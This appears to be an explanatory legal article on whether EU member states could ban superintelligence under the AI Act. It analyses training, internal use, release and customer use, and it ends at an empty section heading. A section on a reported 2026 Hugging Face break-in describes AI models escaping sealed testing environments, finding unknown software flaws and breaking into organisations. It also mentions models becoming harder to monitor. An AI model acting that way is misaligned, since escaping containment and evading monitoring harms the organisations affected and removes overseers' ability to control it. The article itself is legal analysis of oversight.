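# Can an EU Member State Ban Superintelligence Under the AI Act?

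## The AI Act, superintelligence bans and the limits EU law sets on member states

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and sets one body of rules for all 27 member states. Superintelligence, a term for AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, is not defined in EU law. Campaigners and some legislators want to prohibit its development. Inside the EU, this could be done through a national ban, which one member state would pass for its own territory, or a Union ban, which the EU institutions would pass for all member states. Whether a national ban is possible depends on how the EU treaties divide lawmaking power and how much of the subject the AI Act already governs.

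### What a superintelligence ban is

The best-known wording comes from the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, launched in October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" (reproduced in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Among the first to sign were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the American political strategist Steve Bannon.

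Because the prohibition is conditional, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. It is also a single sentence, far from a draft law. It has no penalty, no technical test for recognising superintelligence, and no authority to decide when scientists agree or the public has consented. The definition is also unsettled. Hardin describes superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, rather than "essentially all", so a law using Hardin's wording would prohibit more.

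On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a US bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. The bill was unlikely to pass Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a UK bill on 8 September against the "development, deployment and operation" of superintelligent systems, which the government declined to support.

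No EU government or national parliament is known to have proposed a national ban on superintelligence. Searches for one in the Dutch, German and Swedish parliaments found none, and any bill in the other 24 member states has attracted little notice.

The closest proposal to a national ban on superintelligence is Dutch. *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie* (2026), by Dassen, a Volt member of the Dutch House of Representatives, asks the cabinet to work for a worldwide coalition that would ban AI posing too great a risk to human dignity and conclude a non-proliferation treaty modelled on the one for nuclear weapons. It also asks the cabinet to press for a stricter AI Act. Both requests call for negotiations with other countries and would not put a ban on superintelligence into Dutch law. Limited parliamentary support for regulation may explain why nobody in The Hague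 has gone further. Dassen counted 40 parliamentary motions that dealt mainly with the opportunities of AI and 29 that expressed some concern, of which only eight asked for regulation.

Swedish Green MPs have come closer to the legal problem, although they propose less than a ban. *För en säker och hållbar AI*, a motion from the 2025/26 session by Ali Elmi and two co-signatories, proposes independent safety reviews for the most powerful AI systems and a reliable off-switch. The MPs argue that Sweden should go ahead of the EU and supplement its rules, but they do not discuss whether EU law would allow this. A government drafting a national ban would have to address that question.

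Members of the European Parliament have also discussed treaties. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reported a debate on 22 October in which the German member Sergey Lagodinsky called for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" and another German member, Axel Voss, called for an inspection regime like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Soares reports no call for an EU ban. Three weeks after the debate, the Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026), the resolution included a request for an international agreement.

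### How EU law binds a national parliament

The British Parliament can pass Sobel's bill on its own authority, but the parliament of an EU member state must first check which laws the EU has already passed and what form they take.

The AI Act is a regulation. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's two main treaties, a regulation applies directly in every member state, without a national law. Many other EU laws are directives, which set a result that each national parliament must write its own law to reach. Because the AI Act applies directly, a company in Lisbon has had to obey its first prohibitions since February 2025, whether or not the Portuguese parliament passed a law on them.

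EU law also overrides national law. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, established this principle, known as primacy, in *Costa v ENEL* in 1964. In *Simmenthal* in 1978, it held that national judges must not apply a national statute that conflicts with EU law, even if parliament passed the statute after the EU law, and must not wait for parliament to repeal it. The statute is not repealed, but nobody can enforce it where it conflicts with EU law. A developer charged under a national ban could therefore raise the AI Act as a defence in an ordinary criminal court.

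Primacy matters only where EU and national law conflict, and the EU cannot legislate on everything. The treaties give some subjects, such as customs duties, to the EU alone and leave others to the states. The internal market, in which goods, services, people and capital move freely between member states, is a shared competence, which means that both the EU and the states may legislate on it. Under Article 2 TFEU, a state may do so only to the extent that the EU has not. Under a protocol to the treaties, an EU law restricts the states only on the points it governs, so they may still legislate on the rest of the subject.

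How far EU law stops member states from setting their own rules on a point depends on the type of harmonisation, the replacement of differing national rules with common EU rules. Suppose EU law caps the amount of lead in a toy. Minimum harmonisation would require every state to enforce the cap but let a state set a lower one, so long as it respects the treaty rules on trade between member states. Maximum harmonisation would also require every state to enforce the cap, but no state could turn away a toy that meets it, even if its own experts thought the cap should be lower. EU toy-safety law is maximum harmonisation, with narrow exceptions, so a manufacturer can sell the same toy in all 27 states.

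A member state's law is pre-empted when EU law already governs the same matter and leaves no room for a stricter national rule. A national limit on lead in toys is pre-empted because it meets both conditions. A national law on the opening hours of toy shops is not, because the EU toy-safety rules do not cover opening hours. A state that wants to ban superintelligence therefore has to check whether the AI Act governs what the ban covers and, if so, whether it leaves room for a stricter national rule.

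### What the AI Act contains

The comparison with toys is fairly close. Smuha (2025), a law professor in Leuven, calls the Act "product safety legislation at heart" in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, because it treats AI systems as products that have to meet common European requirements before they circulate. According to Smuha, the EU wanted to protect health, safety and fundamental rights where existing law fell short. It also feared that member states would split the single market by writing their own AI rules, which some had already begun to explore.

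The second motive explains the Act's main legal basis. Every EU law must rest on a treaty article that gives the Union power to pass it. The AI Act, adopted in June 2024, rests mostly on Article 114 TFEU, which lets the EU align national laws so that the internal market works. A second basis, Article 16 TFEU, concerns personal data and supports only a few rules on police use of AI, such as those on remote biometric identification.

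Most of the Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. At the top is Article 5, a short list of prohibited practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* page counts nine:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases
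- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- biometric categorisation to deduce protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public spaces
- generating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material

The 2026 amendments added a ninth prohibition to Article 5, and it applies from December 2026. A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

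Article 5 does not ban superintelligence or AI above any level of capability. Each entry describes something a person or company does with AI, or builds it to do, so Article 5 does not cover a very capable system that does none of these things. *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, published by the campaign group PauseAI, reports that the group's head, Maxime Fournes, told members of the European Parliament that the Act "was not designed to address the existential risk" from a race to superintelligence, which is a fair description of the text of Article 5.

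The tier below the prohibitions covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they meet strict requirements. Some are parts of products that EU safety law already covers, including toys and medical devices. Others are used for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants, detecting cheating in exams or scoring credit. Their providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and show that the systems are accurate and secure. The 2026 amendments postponed many of these duties. Lighter transparency rules apply to chatbots and to synthetic images, audio and text, and most remaining AI systems carry no new obligations.

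Superintelligence fits most naturally under the rules for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as large language models. Legislators added these rules to the original draft after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of systemic-risk models, the most capable class, must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission may also place a model below that threshold in this class, or accept a provider's argument that a model above it does not belong there.

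Capability does count here. In its published questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission lists the possibility that a powerful model could "escape human control" as an example of systemic risk. Much the same fear motivates the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence. But the Act addresses this risk by imposing duties on providers. A provider that assesses and reduces the risks may put the model on the market, and the Act sets no threshold above which a company is forbidden to build one.

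Enforcement follows the same division. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce providers' duties by demanding information, evaluating models and requiring providers to restrict or withdraw them, and the Commission has been able to impose fines. The Commission is therefore already the main regulator of the models most likely to lead to superintelligence.

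According to Recital 1, part of the Act's preamble, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to do so. How this affects a national ban is open to dispute. The Commission also states that research, development and prototyping before release are "not subject to this regulation", and a ban on developing superintelligence would apply mainly at that stage. The Act therefore appears to rule out such a ban if Recital 1 covers it, but to leave the matter to member states if the exclusion for work before release applies.

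### Who makes and interprets EU law

Three institutions make EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts legislation and, with few exceptions, is the only body that can propose it. The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect directly, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the national governments, can each amend a proposal, which becomes law only if both approve the same text. For the AI Act, this process took more than three years, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to a political agreement in December 2023 and the signing in June 2024.

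Adding a prohibition to Article 5 means going through the Commission, Parliament and Council again. The Commission can update the list of high-risk uses by a simpler procedure, but it cannot use that procedure to change the list of prohibited practices.

The Court of Justice interprets EU law when a national court asks it to, and rules on whether a member state has broken that law when the Commission or another member state brings a case. The Court therefore has the final say on whether a national ban on superintelligence is lawful under EU law, even if a government reads the AI Act differently.

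A government that wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence needs to know whether a member state may act alone and, if not, who can act in its place.

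## Which stage of development to prohibit

The word "development" covers training an AI model, using it within the company, releasing it and supplying it to customers. The AI Act treats these steps differently, so a government that wants to ban the development of superintelligence has to decide which steps to prohibit and check each one against the Act.

### An example bill

The following hypothetical bill has one clause for each step, applies in one member state's territory and uses the "essentially all cognitive tasks" definition of superintelligence.

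- Clause A (training): No one may train an AI model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations, or train a model of any size with the aim of creating superintelligence.
- Clause B (internal use): No developer may run a model of the kind described in clause A inside its own organisation, wherever the training took place.
- Clause C (release): No one may place such a model on the market.
- Clause D (customer use): No customer may use such a model or a product built on it.

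The 10^27 figure is a placeholder. It is a hundred times the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so the Act would presume systemic risk in any general-purpose model above it, once the Act applied to that model. A compute threshold is fairly easy to check, but it measures the size of a training run, not what the resulting model can do. Better algorithms might produce superintelligence from a smaller run, so clause A also bans training with that aim. A prosecutor would have to prove the aim, probably from the company's internal plans or statements to investors. The bill leaves out military and national-security projects, which Article 2(3) separately excludes from the Act.

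Clauses C and D alone would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, because a company could train it and use it privately without ever selling it. Companies already use models privately for long periods. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is most concerned about companies that use their best internal models to design and train the next ones. If AI systems take over much of that work, capabilities could rise very quickly without the public knowing. A government that fears losing control of AI therefore needs clauses A and B most, but those cover the two steps where it is hardest to establish whether the AI Act applies.

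### Release and customer use

Clause C bans release, which the Act plainly governs. The Act applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", and Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as first making a system or model available on the Union market. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on these rules, lists the Commission's examples of release. They include uploading a model to a public repository, offering it through a cloud service and building it into a chatbot or phone app. Any realistic way of offering superintelligence to the public would count, whether or not users pay. Clause C would therefore forbid a release that the Act would allow if the provider met its duties.

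The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on providers. Customers come under a different part of the Act because they normally use an AI system, meaning a model together with the software that makes it usable. The Act's prohibitions and its rules for high-risk uses bind both providers and "deployers", the businesses and public bodies in the Union that use AI systems under their own authority. A person who uses a chatbot for private purposes is not a deployer and has no duties, although the company supplying the chatbot does. Clause D would ban that private use too, but the Act already regulates most of the use the clause would prohibit.

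### Training

Training happens before release, a stage the Act mostly excludes. Under Article 2(8), the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model until someone places it on the market or puts it into service. Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Commercial laboratories benefit from this as much as universities. Recital 25 says that the Act should not apply to "product-oriented research, testing and development activity" before release. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. On a literal reading, a model still at the research stage is not yet a general-purpose AI model under the Act, however capable it is, so it cannot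 be a systemic-risk model either. The 2026 amendments did not remove these exclusions. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, still lists research carve-outs among the provisions on scope.

The definition of a provider supports the same conclusion. The Act's duties for models fall on providers, and a company becomes a provider by developing a model and placing it on the market. A company that trains a model but never releases or uses it does not become a provider by doing so.

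It is less certain how much of the training process Article 2(8) excludes. Pistillo divides the usual process into planning and experiments, pre-training (in which the model learns from very large amounts of data), and post-training (which refines the result). Pistillo thinks the exclusion might cover all of these activities or only some. However, Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a shorter version of the memorandum, puts all of them outside the Act.

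The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. According to Freshfields, the guidelines start a general-purpose model's lifecycle at the first large pre-training run and treat it as the same model from then on. The starting point matters because, under recital 114, providers of systemic-risk models should take appropriate measures against those risks throughout the lifecycle. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that these duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

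This seems to contradict Article 2(8), since the Act cannot both exclude development before release and impose duties from the first day of pre-training. The two can be reconciled if a model comes under the Act on release and the duties then also cover how the company developed it. For example, two companies in the same member state might each train a model with more than 10^25 operations. One plans to sell access to its model. Once it starts selling, it will have to show that it assessed and reduced the risks of development, which it can hardly do if it ignored them at the time. It must also notify the Commission that the model has crossed the threshold, and Freshfields points out that this notification can be due before training ends if the company can foresee that the model will cross it. The other company trains its model as an experiment, studies it briefly and deletes it. That model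 never reaches the market or enters service, so the duties never apply to its development.

For companies that intend to release their models, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice goes further. Providers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have done so. Pistillo reports that signatories commit to proceed with development only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. The commitment is already a conditional stop on training, though the company itself judges whether the condition is met.

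A developer charged under clause A would use all this to argue that the Act already governs the training of commercial models, and does so through risk management rather than prohibition. Article 55, which sets the duties for systemic-risk models, supports that argument in binding text because it requires providers to address risks that may stem from a model's development. The government would answer that Article 2(8) is equally binding and much more direct, and that neither guidelines nor recitals can change it. Pistillo cites a line of Court of Justice rulings against using recitals to depart from the articles of a law.

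The government has the stronger argument if nobody intends to release or use the model, but the outcome is uncertain if a release is planned. Clause A does not distinguish between these cases, and the distinction would be hard to draft because a company can train a model first and decide later whether to release or use it.

### Internal use

The Act does not expressly mention a developer's internal use of its own model, whereas California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from such use. Pistillo calls this use internal deployment and argues that it can still bring a model under the Act, but that the work preceding it falls outside the Act.

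The best textual support for applying the Act to internal use is its definition of putting into service, which covers supplying a system to someone else for first use or "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives its engineers in Dublin an internal coding assistant seems to do the latter. Pistillo finds further support in the definition of a deployer, which covers any organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, regardless of who built it. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU when someone uses their systems' output in the Union, so it might cover an American laboratory that sends the results of an internal research system to staff in Europe. Pistillo even suggests that use inside a business could count as placing on the market, but concedes that this strains the ordinary meaning of the phrase.

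Most of these arguments concern AI systems, and a developer would object that the rules on models are the relevant ones for superintelligence. For general-purpose models, Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market, not putting into service. Under Recital 97, the duties likewise "should apply once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market". On that view, a company could run its most powerful model internally for years without owing any of the Act's duties for models.

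Pistillo replies that, under another part of recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A model that writes code, runs experiments or trains a successor needs access to tools, data and computers, and connecting it to them makes it part of a system. Hardly any serious internal use would then fall outside the Act. Pistillo adds that, under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly apply to a modest internal system with a narrow model but not to a company's most capable models.

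Recital 97 also exempts "purely internal processes" from the duties for models if they are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Conversely, the Commission's guidelines treat internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to such a product or service or affects the rights of people in the Union. Neither text explains "essential". A company that uses an unreleased model to write most of the code for its next commercial model would struggle to deny that the process is essential, but it could argue that its engineers would have managed without the model, only more slowly. The recital weakens this defence for the models in the example bill, because it also states that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

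A developer might also rely on Article 2(6), which excludes AI "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development. Unlike the exclusion in Article 2(8), this one continues to apply after the AI enters use. It is narrow because recital 25 keeps any other AI system within the Act, even if someone uses it for research. A general-purpose model that a company uses for both experiments and accounting does not qualify.

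The Act does not define scientific research. Pistillo looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes small-scale experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at products. By analogy, Article 2(6) would exclude from the Act models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour, but not a model that a company uses to improve its next product. Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has limits, since the Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and the EU's data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. A court that preferred the data protection approach would exclude far more of what AI companies do from the Act. Even on the narrower approach, a public laboratory that built superintelligence purely to study it could claim that the Act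 did not apply at either the training or the internal-use stage.

Where a model is used is less of a problem for clause B than for the Commission. Pistillo notes that nobody knows how the courts will interpret "in the Union", which matters a great deal when a company in California uses its model there. A national ban applies mainly to developers and staff on the state's own territory, and their use of a model is use in the Union under almost any interpretation.

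Pistillo's interpretation fits the provisions together well, but it relies on a recital to bring in models that Article 2(1) does not expressly mention, and Pistillo calls the question open. The memorandum was written for an academic commentary on the Act. The commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, likewise says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". The Commission has not settled the question. It told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that internal use, including testing, might count as placing on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately.

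### The Hugging Face break-in

Whether the Act covers models in testing became a pressing question after a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed testing environment by themselves and found previously unknown software flaws. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI's technical report attributed the "broadest confirmed role" to an internal-only research model. Anthropic then reported that one of its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and Google disclosed a similar case in September.

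OpenAI kept a model for internal research and had not released it to customers, so the Act applies to that model only if it covers testing or internal use. The plain words of Article 2(8) exclude testing before release, which supports lawyers who doubt that the Act applies. Their opponents' main textual argument, as MLex describes it, is that the exclusion does not extend to real-world testing. But a company that seals its test environment does not intend to test in the real world, and the Act does not address what happens if the model gets there anyway. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" for an agent that leaves a controlled environment. His argument is a good reason to close any gap in the Act, but it does not show that the current text has none.

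Sergey Lagodinsky, the German MEP who helped negotiate the Act and later called for an AI restraint treaty, wants the Commission to clarify the exclusion. If it is as broad as some lawyers believe, he said, the Act "would need to be updated". He thought the Commission's promise to look at each case did not provide enough legal certainty. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how the AI Office may use its powers on a model before its release.

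The Commission's conduct suggests that it rejects the broadest reading. Soares reports that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after models escaped from testing in May and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. A company can only owe such a report if the Act applies. The admission would be weaker evidence if the models were already on the market.

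The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it demanded information from leading developers on security and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. MLex puts the number of companies at more than 30. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson said on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. These measures are of little use against a model that was never on the market. The Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring models and AI that improves itself.

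OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In November, the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

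The Commission may open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing them, although its spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exclusion. This theory depends on duties that extend back before release, so it is easier to apply to a model the company sells than to one it keeps for research. If the Commission fines either company on that basis, the company can challenge the fine in the EU courts, which would then have to rule on how far the Act covers testing and internal use.

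### How far the AI Act covers each clause

The table shows the position in early December 2026, before any court has ruled on these questions.

| Clause | Does the AI Act cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A: training | Not covered, but disputed if the developer plans a release | Articles 2(8) and 3(63) and recital 25 exclude work before release. Recital 114 and the Commission's guidelines extend a provider's duties back to pre-training. |
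| B: internal use | Disputed | "Own use" can count as putting a system into service, and recital 97 can then treat the model inside it as placed on the market. Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market for models, and Article 2(6) excludes AI made solely for scientific research. |
| C: release | Covered | Article 2(1) applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market. |
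| D: customer use | Covered, apart from private use | The Act regulates businesses and public bodies that use AI systems in the Union. |

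## Whether the AI Act already rules out a national ban

The AI Act does not rule out a clause of the example bill merely by covering it. A developer challenging the bill would have to show that the Act leaves no room for a stricter national rule. The government would have to show either that the Act leaves room for one or that the clause falls outside the Act.

### Recital 1 and the express permissions

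The developer would start with recital 1, which bars national "restrictions on the development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless the Act explicitly authorises them. Taken literally, this rules out all four clauses, because clause A restricts development, clause C restricts marketing, and clauses B and D restrict use. Smuha reads the sentence literally. Under recital 3, the Act should also prevent differences between national laws that hamper innovation. If a large training run were a crime in one member state and legal in another, that would be such a difference.

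The words "unless explicitly authorised" matter because the Act authorises a few stricter national laws. Article 2(11) lets states keep or introduce laws "more favourable to workers" on employers' use of AI. According to the text in AI Act Explorer's *Article 2*, the 2026 amendments did not change this provision. Article 5(5) lets states pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and Article 26(10) does the same for identification from recorded footage. Police may use live identification in public spaces only if national law provides for it. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 37*, states "remain free" to refuse this within the Act's "exhaustive framework".

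The developer would argue that this list of permissions is complete. If states were already free to pass stricter laws, legislators would not have needed to grant that freedom for workers and biometrics. None of the permissions fits a ban on superintelligence. Article 2(11) might support a law against employers using superintelligence to monitor or dismiss staff, but it would not support a ban meant to protect the public from a loss of control over AI.

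Recital 9 leaves room for two other kinds of national law that limit the use of AI. The first is law that "falls outside the scope of this Regulation". The second is law that pursues legitimate public interests other than the Act's own, such as labour law and laws protecting minors, to the extent that it is not specific to AI. The example bill is not of the second kind, because it is specific to AI and aims at public safety, which the Act also pursues.

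A government might seek a similar result through general law. In 2022 the Dutch government used planning rules to halt most new hyperscale data centres for nine months. A permanent limit of that kind, adopted to save land and electricity, could also keep out the largest training runs. But a court would probably treat the limit as an AI restriction if the parliamentary record showed that its real purpose was to stop superintelligence.

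### How much of the field the Act occupies

An EU law can harmonise a matter without imposing any duties on it. This weakens the argument, which the government might make, that a national ban would fill a gap because the Act contains no rule on superintelligence.

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) gave an early warning that the Commission's original proposal would prevent member states from restricting a great deal of software that the EU itself left unregulated. They concluded that the draft occupied the field for all AI systems, because it laid down harmonised rules for their marketing, putting into service and use, and defined them very broadly. Yet nearly all the duties applied to much smaller groups, chiefly high-risk systems. This was unusual, since EU product laws do not normally harmonise matters on which they impose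 no requirements.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius considered that the draft AI Act fully harmonised the marketing of all AI systems. A state that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of AI systems sold on its territory, for example, would need one of the treaty's narrow derogations. They found it unclear whether the draft also fully harmonised the use of AI systems. Earlier product laws of this type had not regulated what users did after installation or first use, so there was little to compare the draft with.

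*Philip Morris*, a 2016 judgment of the Court of Justice on the EU's tobacco directive, gave states a possible argument that the AI Act leaves room for national rules. Tobacco companies argued that the directive was unlawful because it let states add rules such as plain packaging. The Court upheld it, finding that it harmonised only some aspects of packaging and left the others to the states. But that directive referred to "certain aspects" of labelling and expressly allowed states to go further on some points. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found nothing comparable that applied to the whole draft AI Act.

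The final Act gives states slightly stronger grounds for national rules. Besides the permissions for workers and biometrics, Article 26(3) preserves other national duties on deployers of high-risk systems, and Article 50(6) preserves national transparency duties on deployers. Baldini (2025), a doctoral researcher in Florence, places the Act's rules on use between selective harmonisation and residual autonomy for the states. Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”*, accepts that the choice of a regulation points towards maximum harmonisation, but observes that the harmonisation does not seem strictly maximum because of the room the Act leaves to states. These arguments would help a state that required businesses to tell customers about AI, but they would help much less with clause D, since preserving extra duties on users makes sense only if they may use the system.

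*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, offers a stronger version of the 2021 warning. It describes the Act as a "constitutional oddity" that occupies "virtually the entire policy space of AI systems" but imposes duties on only a fraction of those systems. The Act therefore removes more national regulation than it adds at EU level. The article criticises lawyers for concentrating on the Act's detailed requirements and overlooking its main purpose, which is to stop national rules from fragmenting the internal market. It does not object to harmonisation itself.

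If that is right, the lack of a rule on superintelligence does not help the government with clauses C and D, because an AI system subject to no duties is as protected from national bans as one subject to many. Clause A is different, because an act can occupy the whole field of AI systems and still exclude the work that precedes them. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius similarly left military systems out of the harmonised field because the draft excluded them from its scope.

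### The Commission's exclusive powers

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. Before it orders a model off the market, the Commission must follow the Act's procedures and respect the provider's rights. Clause C would let a national prosecutor keep the same model off the market without meeting either requirement. A developer would argue that legislators gave this decision to one authority to prevent 27 national authorities from reaching different decisions.

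The 2026 amendments strengthened this argument. Recital 31 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) refers to the Commission's "exclusive competence as regards general-purpose AI models". It also states that the AI Office should have exclusive supervision of AI systems built on such models when the same company, or companies in the same undertaking, develop both the model and the system, with exceptions, particularly where a specialised national authority already supervises a sector. The exclusive supervision extends to deployers within the same undertaking. This matters for clause B because a laboratory whose engineers use an assistant built on its own model is likely to be both provider and deployer. If the Act applies to that use, the AI Office supervises it.

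The government would answer that Article 88 covers only the enforcement of the EU's rules and does not determine who may make other rules. A prosecutor acting under clause A would enforce national criminal law and would not need to decide whether anyone had complied with the Act. Under recital 15 of the European Union's 2026 amendments, the new prohibition on AI-generated intimate images likewise does not prevent prosecution under national criminal law. That example gives the government limited support, because EU law and national criminal law both prohibit the conduct, whereas clause C would punish a release that EU law permits.

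Article 88 therefore counts against clause C, and against clause B if the Act covers internal use. It adds little against clause A, because the power to enforce rules extends no further than the rules. For clause D, national authorities still supervise customers outside the developer's group, but they apply the Act's rules to those customers and cannot use that role to create a prohibition.

### Whether recital 1 can bind a state

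In *Casa Fleischhandel* in 1989, the Court of Justice held that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. In *Nilsson* in 1998, it added that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from an act's provisions. The government would therefore ask which article of the Act prohibits national restrictions on development.

No article of the AI Act expressly rules out a national ban. Article 1(2) lists what the Act lays down, including harmonised rules for placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, and for placing general-purpose models on the market. It lists no such rules for development. It does list measures to support innovation, chiefly regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision before release. A developer could cite the sandboxes as some evidence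 that the Act governs pre-release work, but companies join them voluntarily, and a ban on training runs above 10^27 operations would affect almost no sandbox projects.

The Act also lacks the free-movement article usual in EU product law. Legislators evidently know how to bar national restrictions in binding text, because they have done so in other laws. Article 4 of the Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted four months after the AI Act to set security rules for digital products, forbids states to impede the sale of products that comply with that law. The EU's 2009 toy-safety directive has a similar article. An article in a 2018 regulation prohibits national laws that require companies to store non-personal data in a particular country, with an exception for public security.

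The history of recital 1 also helps the government. Its sentence about national restrictions dates from the Commission's 2021 draft, which contained neither the research exclusion in Article 2(8) nor any rules on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added both during the negotiations. A government could argue that the word "development" is left over from a draft that did not exclude research. The developer would reply that legislators kept the word when they rewrote other parts of recital 1. They may have meant it to cover the design of systems intended for the market, which the Act does regulate. For instance, high-risk systems must have certain features by the time their providers sell them. On that interpretation, the word has a purpose and does not conflict with Article 2(8).

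None of this makes clause C compatible with the Act. The Court interprets EU law in the light of its wording, context and aims, and can find that harmonisation is complete without a free-movement article. Article 1(2) refers to harmonised rules for releasing models, and later articles set the conditions. A state that prohibits release even when the provider meets those conditions contradicts the articles themselves, and recital 1 only confirms this. The position on use is similar but less certain, because the Act preserves some national duties on deployers.

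#### Models and systems

Recital 1 refers to AI systems, but clauses A, B and C are about models. The Act distinguishes the two, and Article 2(8) mentions both, so a government could argue that recital 1 does not protect models.

The point does not help with clause C, because Article 1(2) expressly covers the release of models. It helps somewhat with clause A, since a training run produces a model before anyone has built a system around it. But the sentence in recital 1 also mentions "AI-based goods and services", and access to a model through the cloud is such a service. A ban on a model is also, in practice, a ban on every system that would need it. A court looking at the Act's purpose would be unlikely to decide the case on the distinction between models and systems alone.

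### Whether states keep control of research

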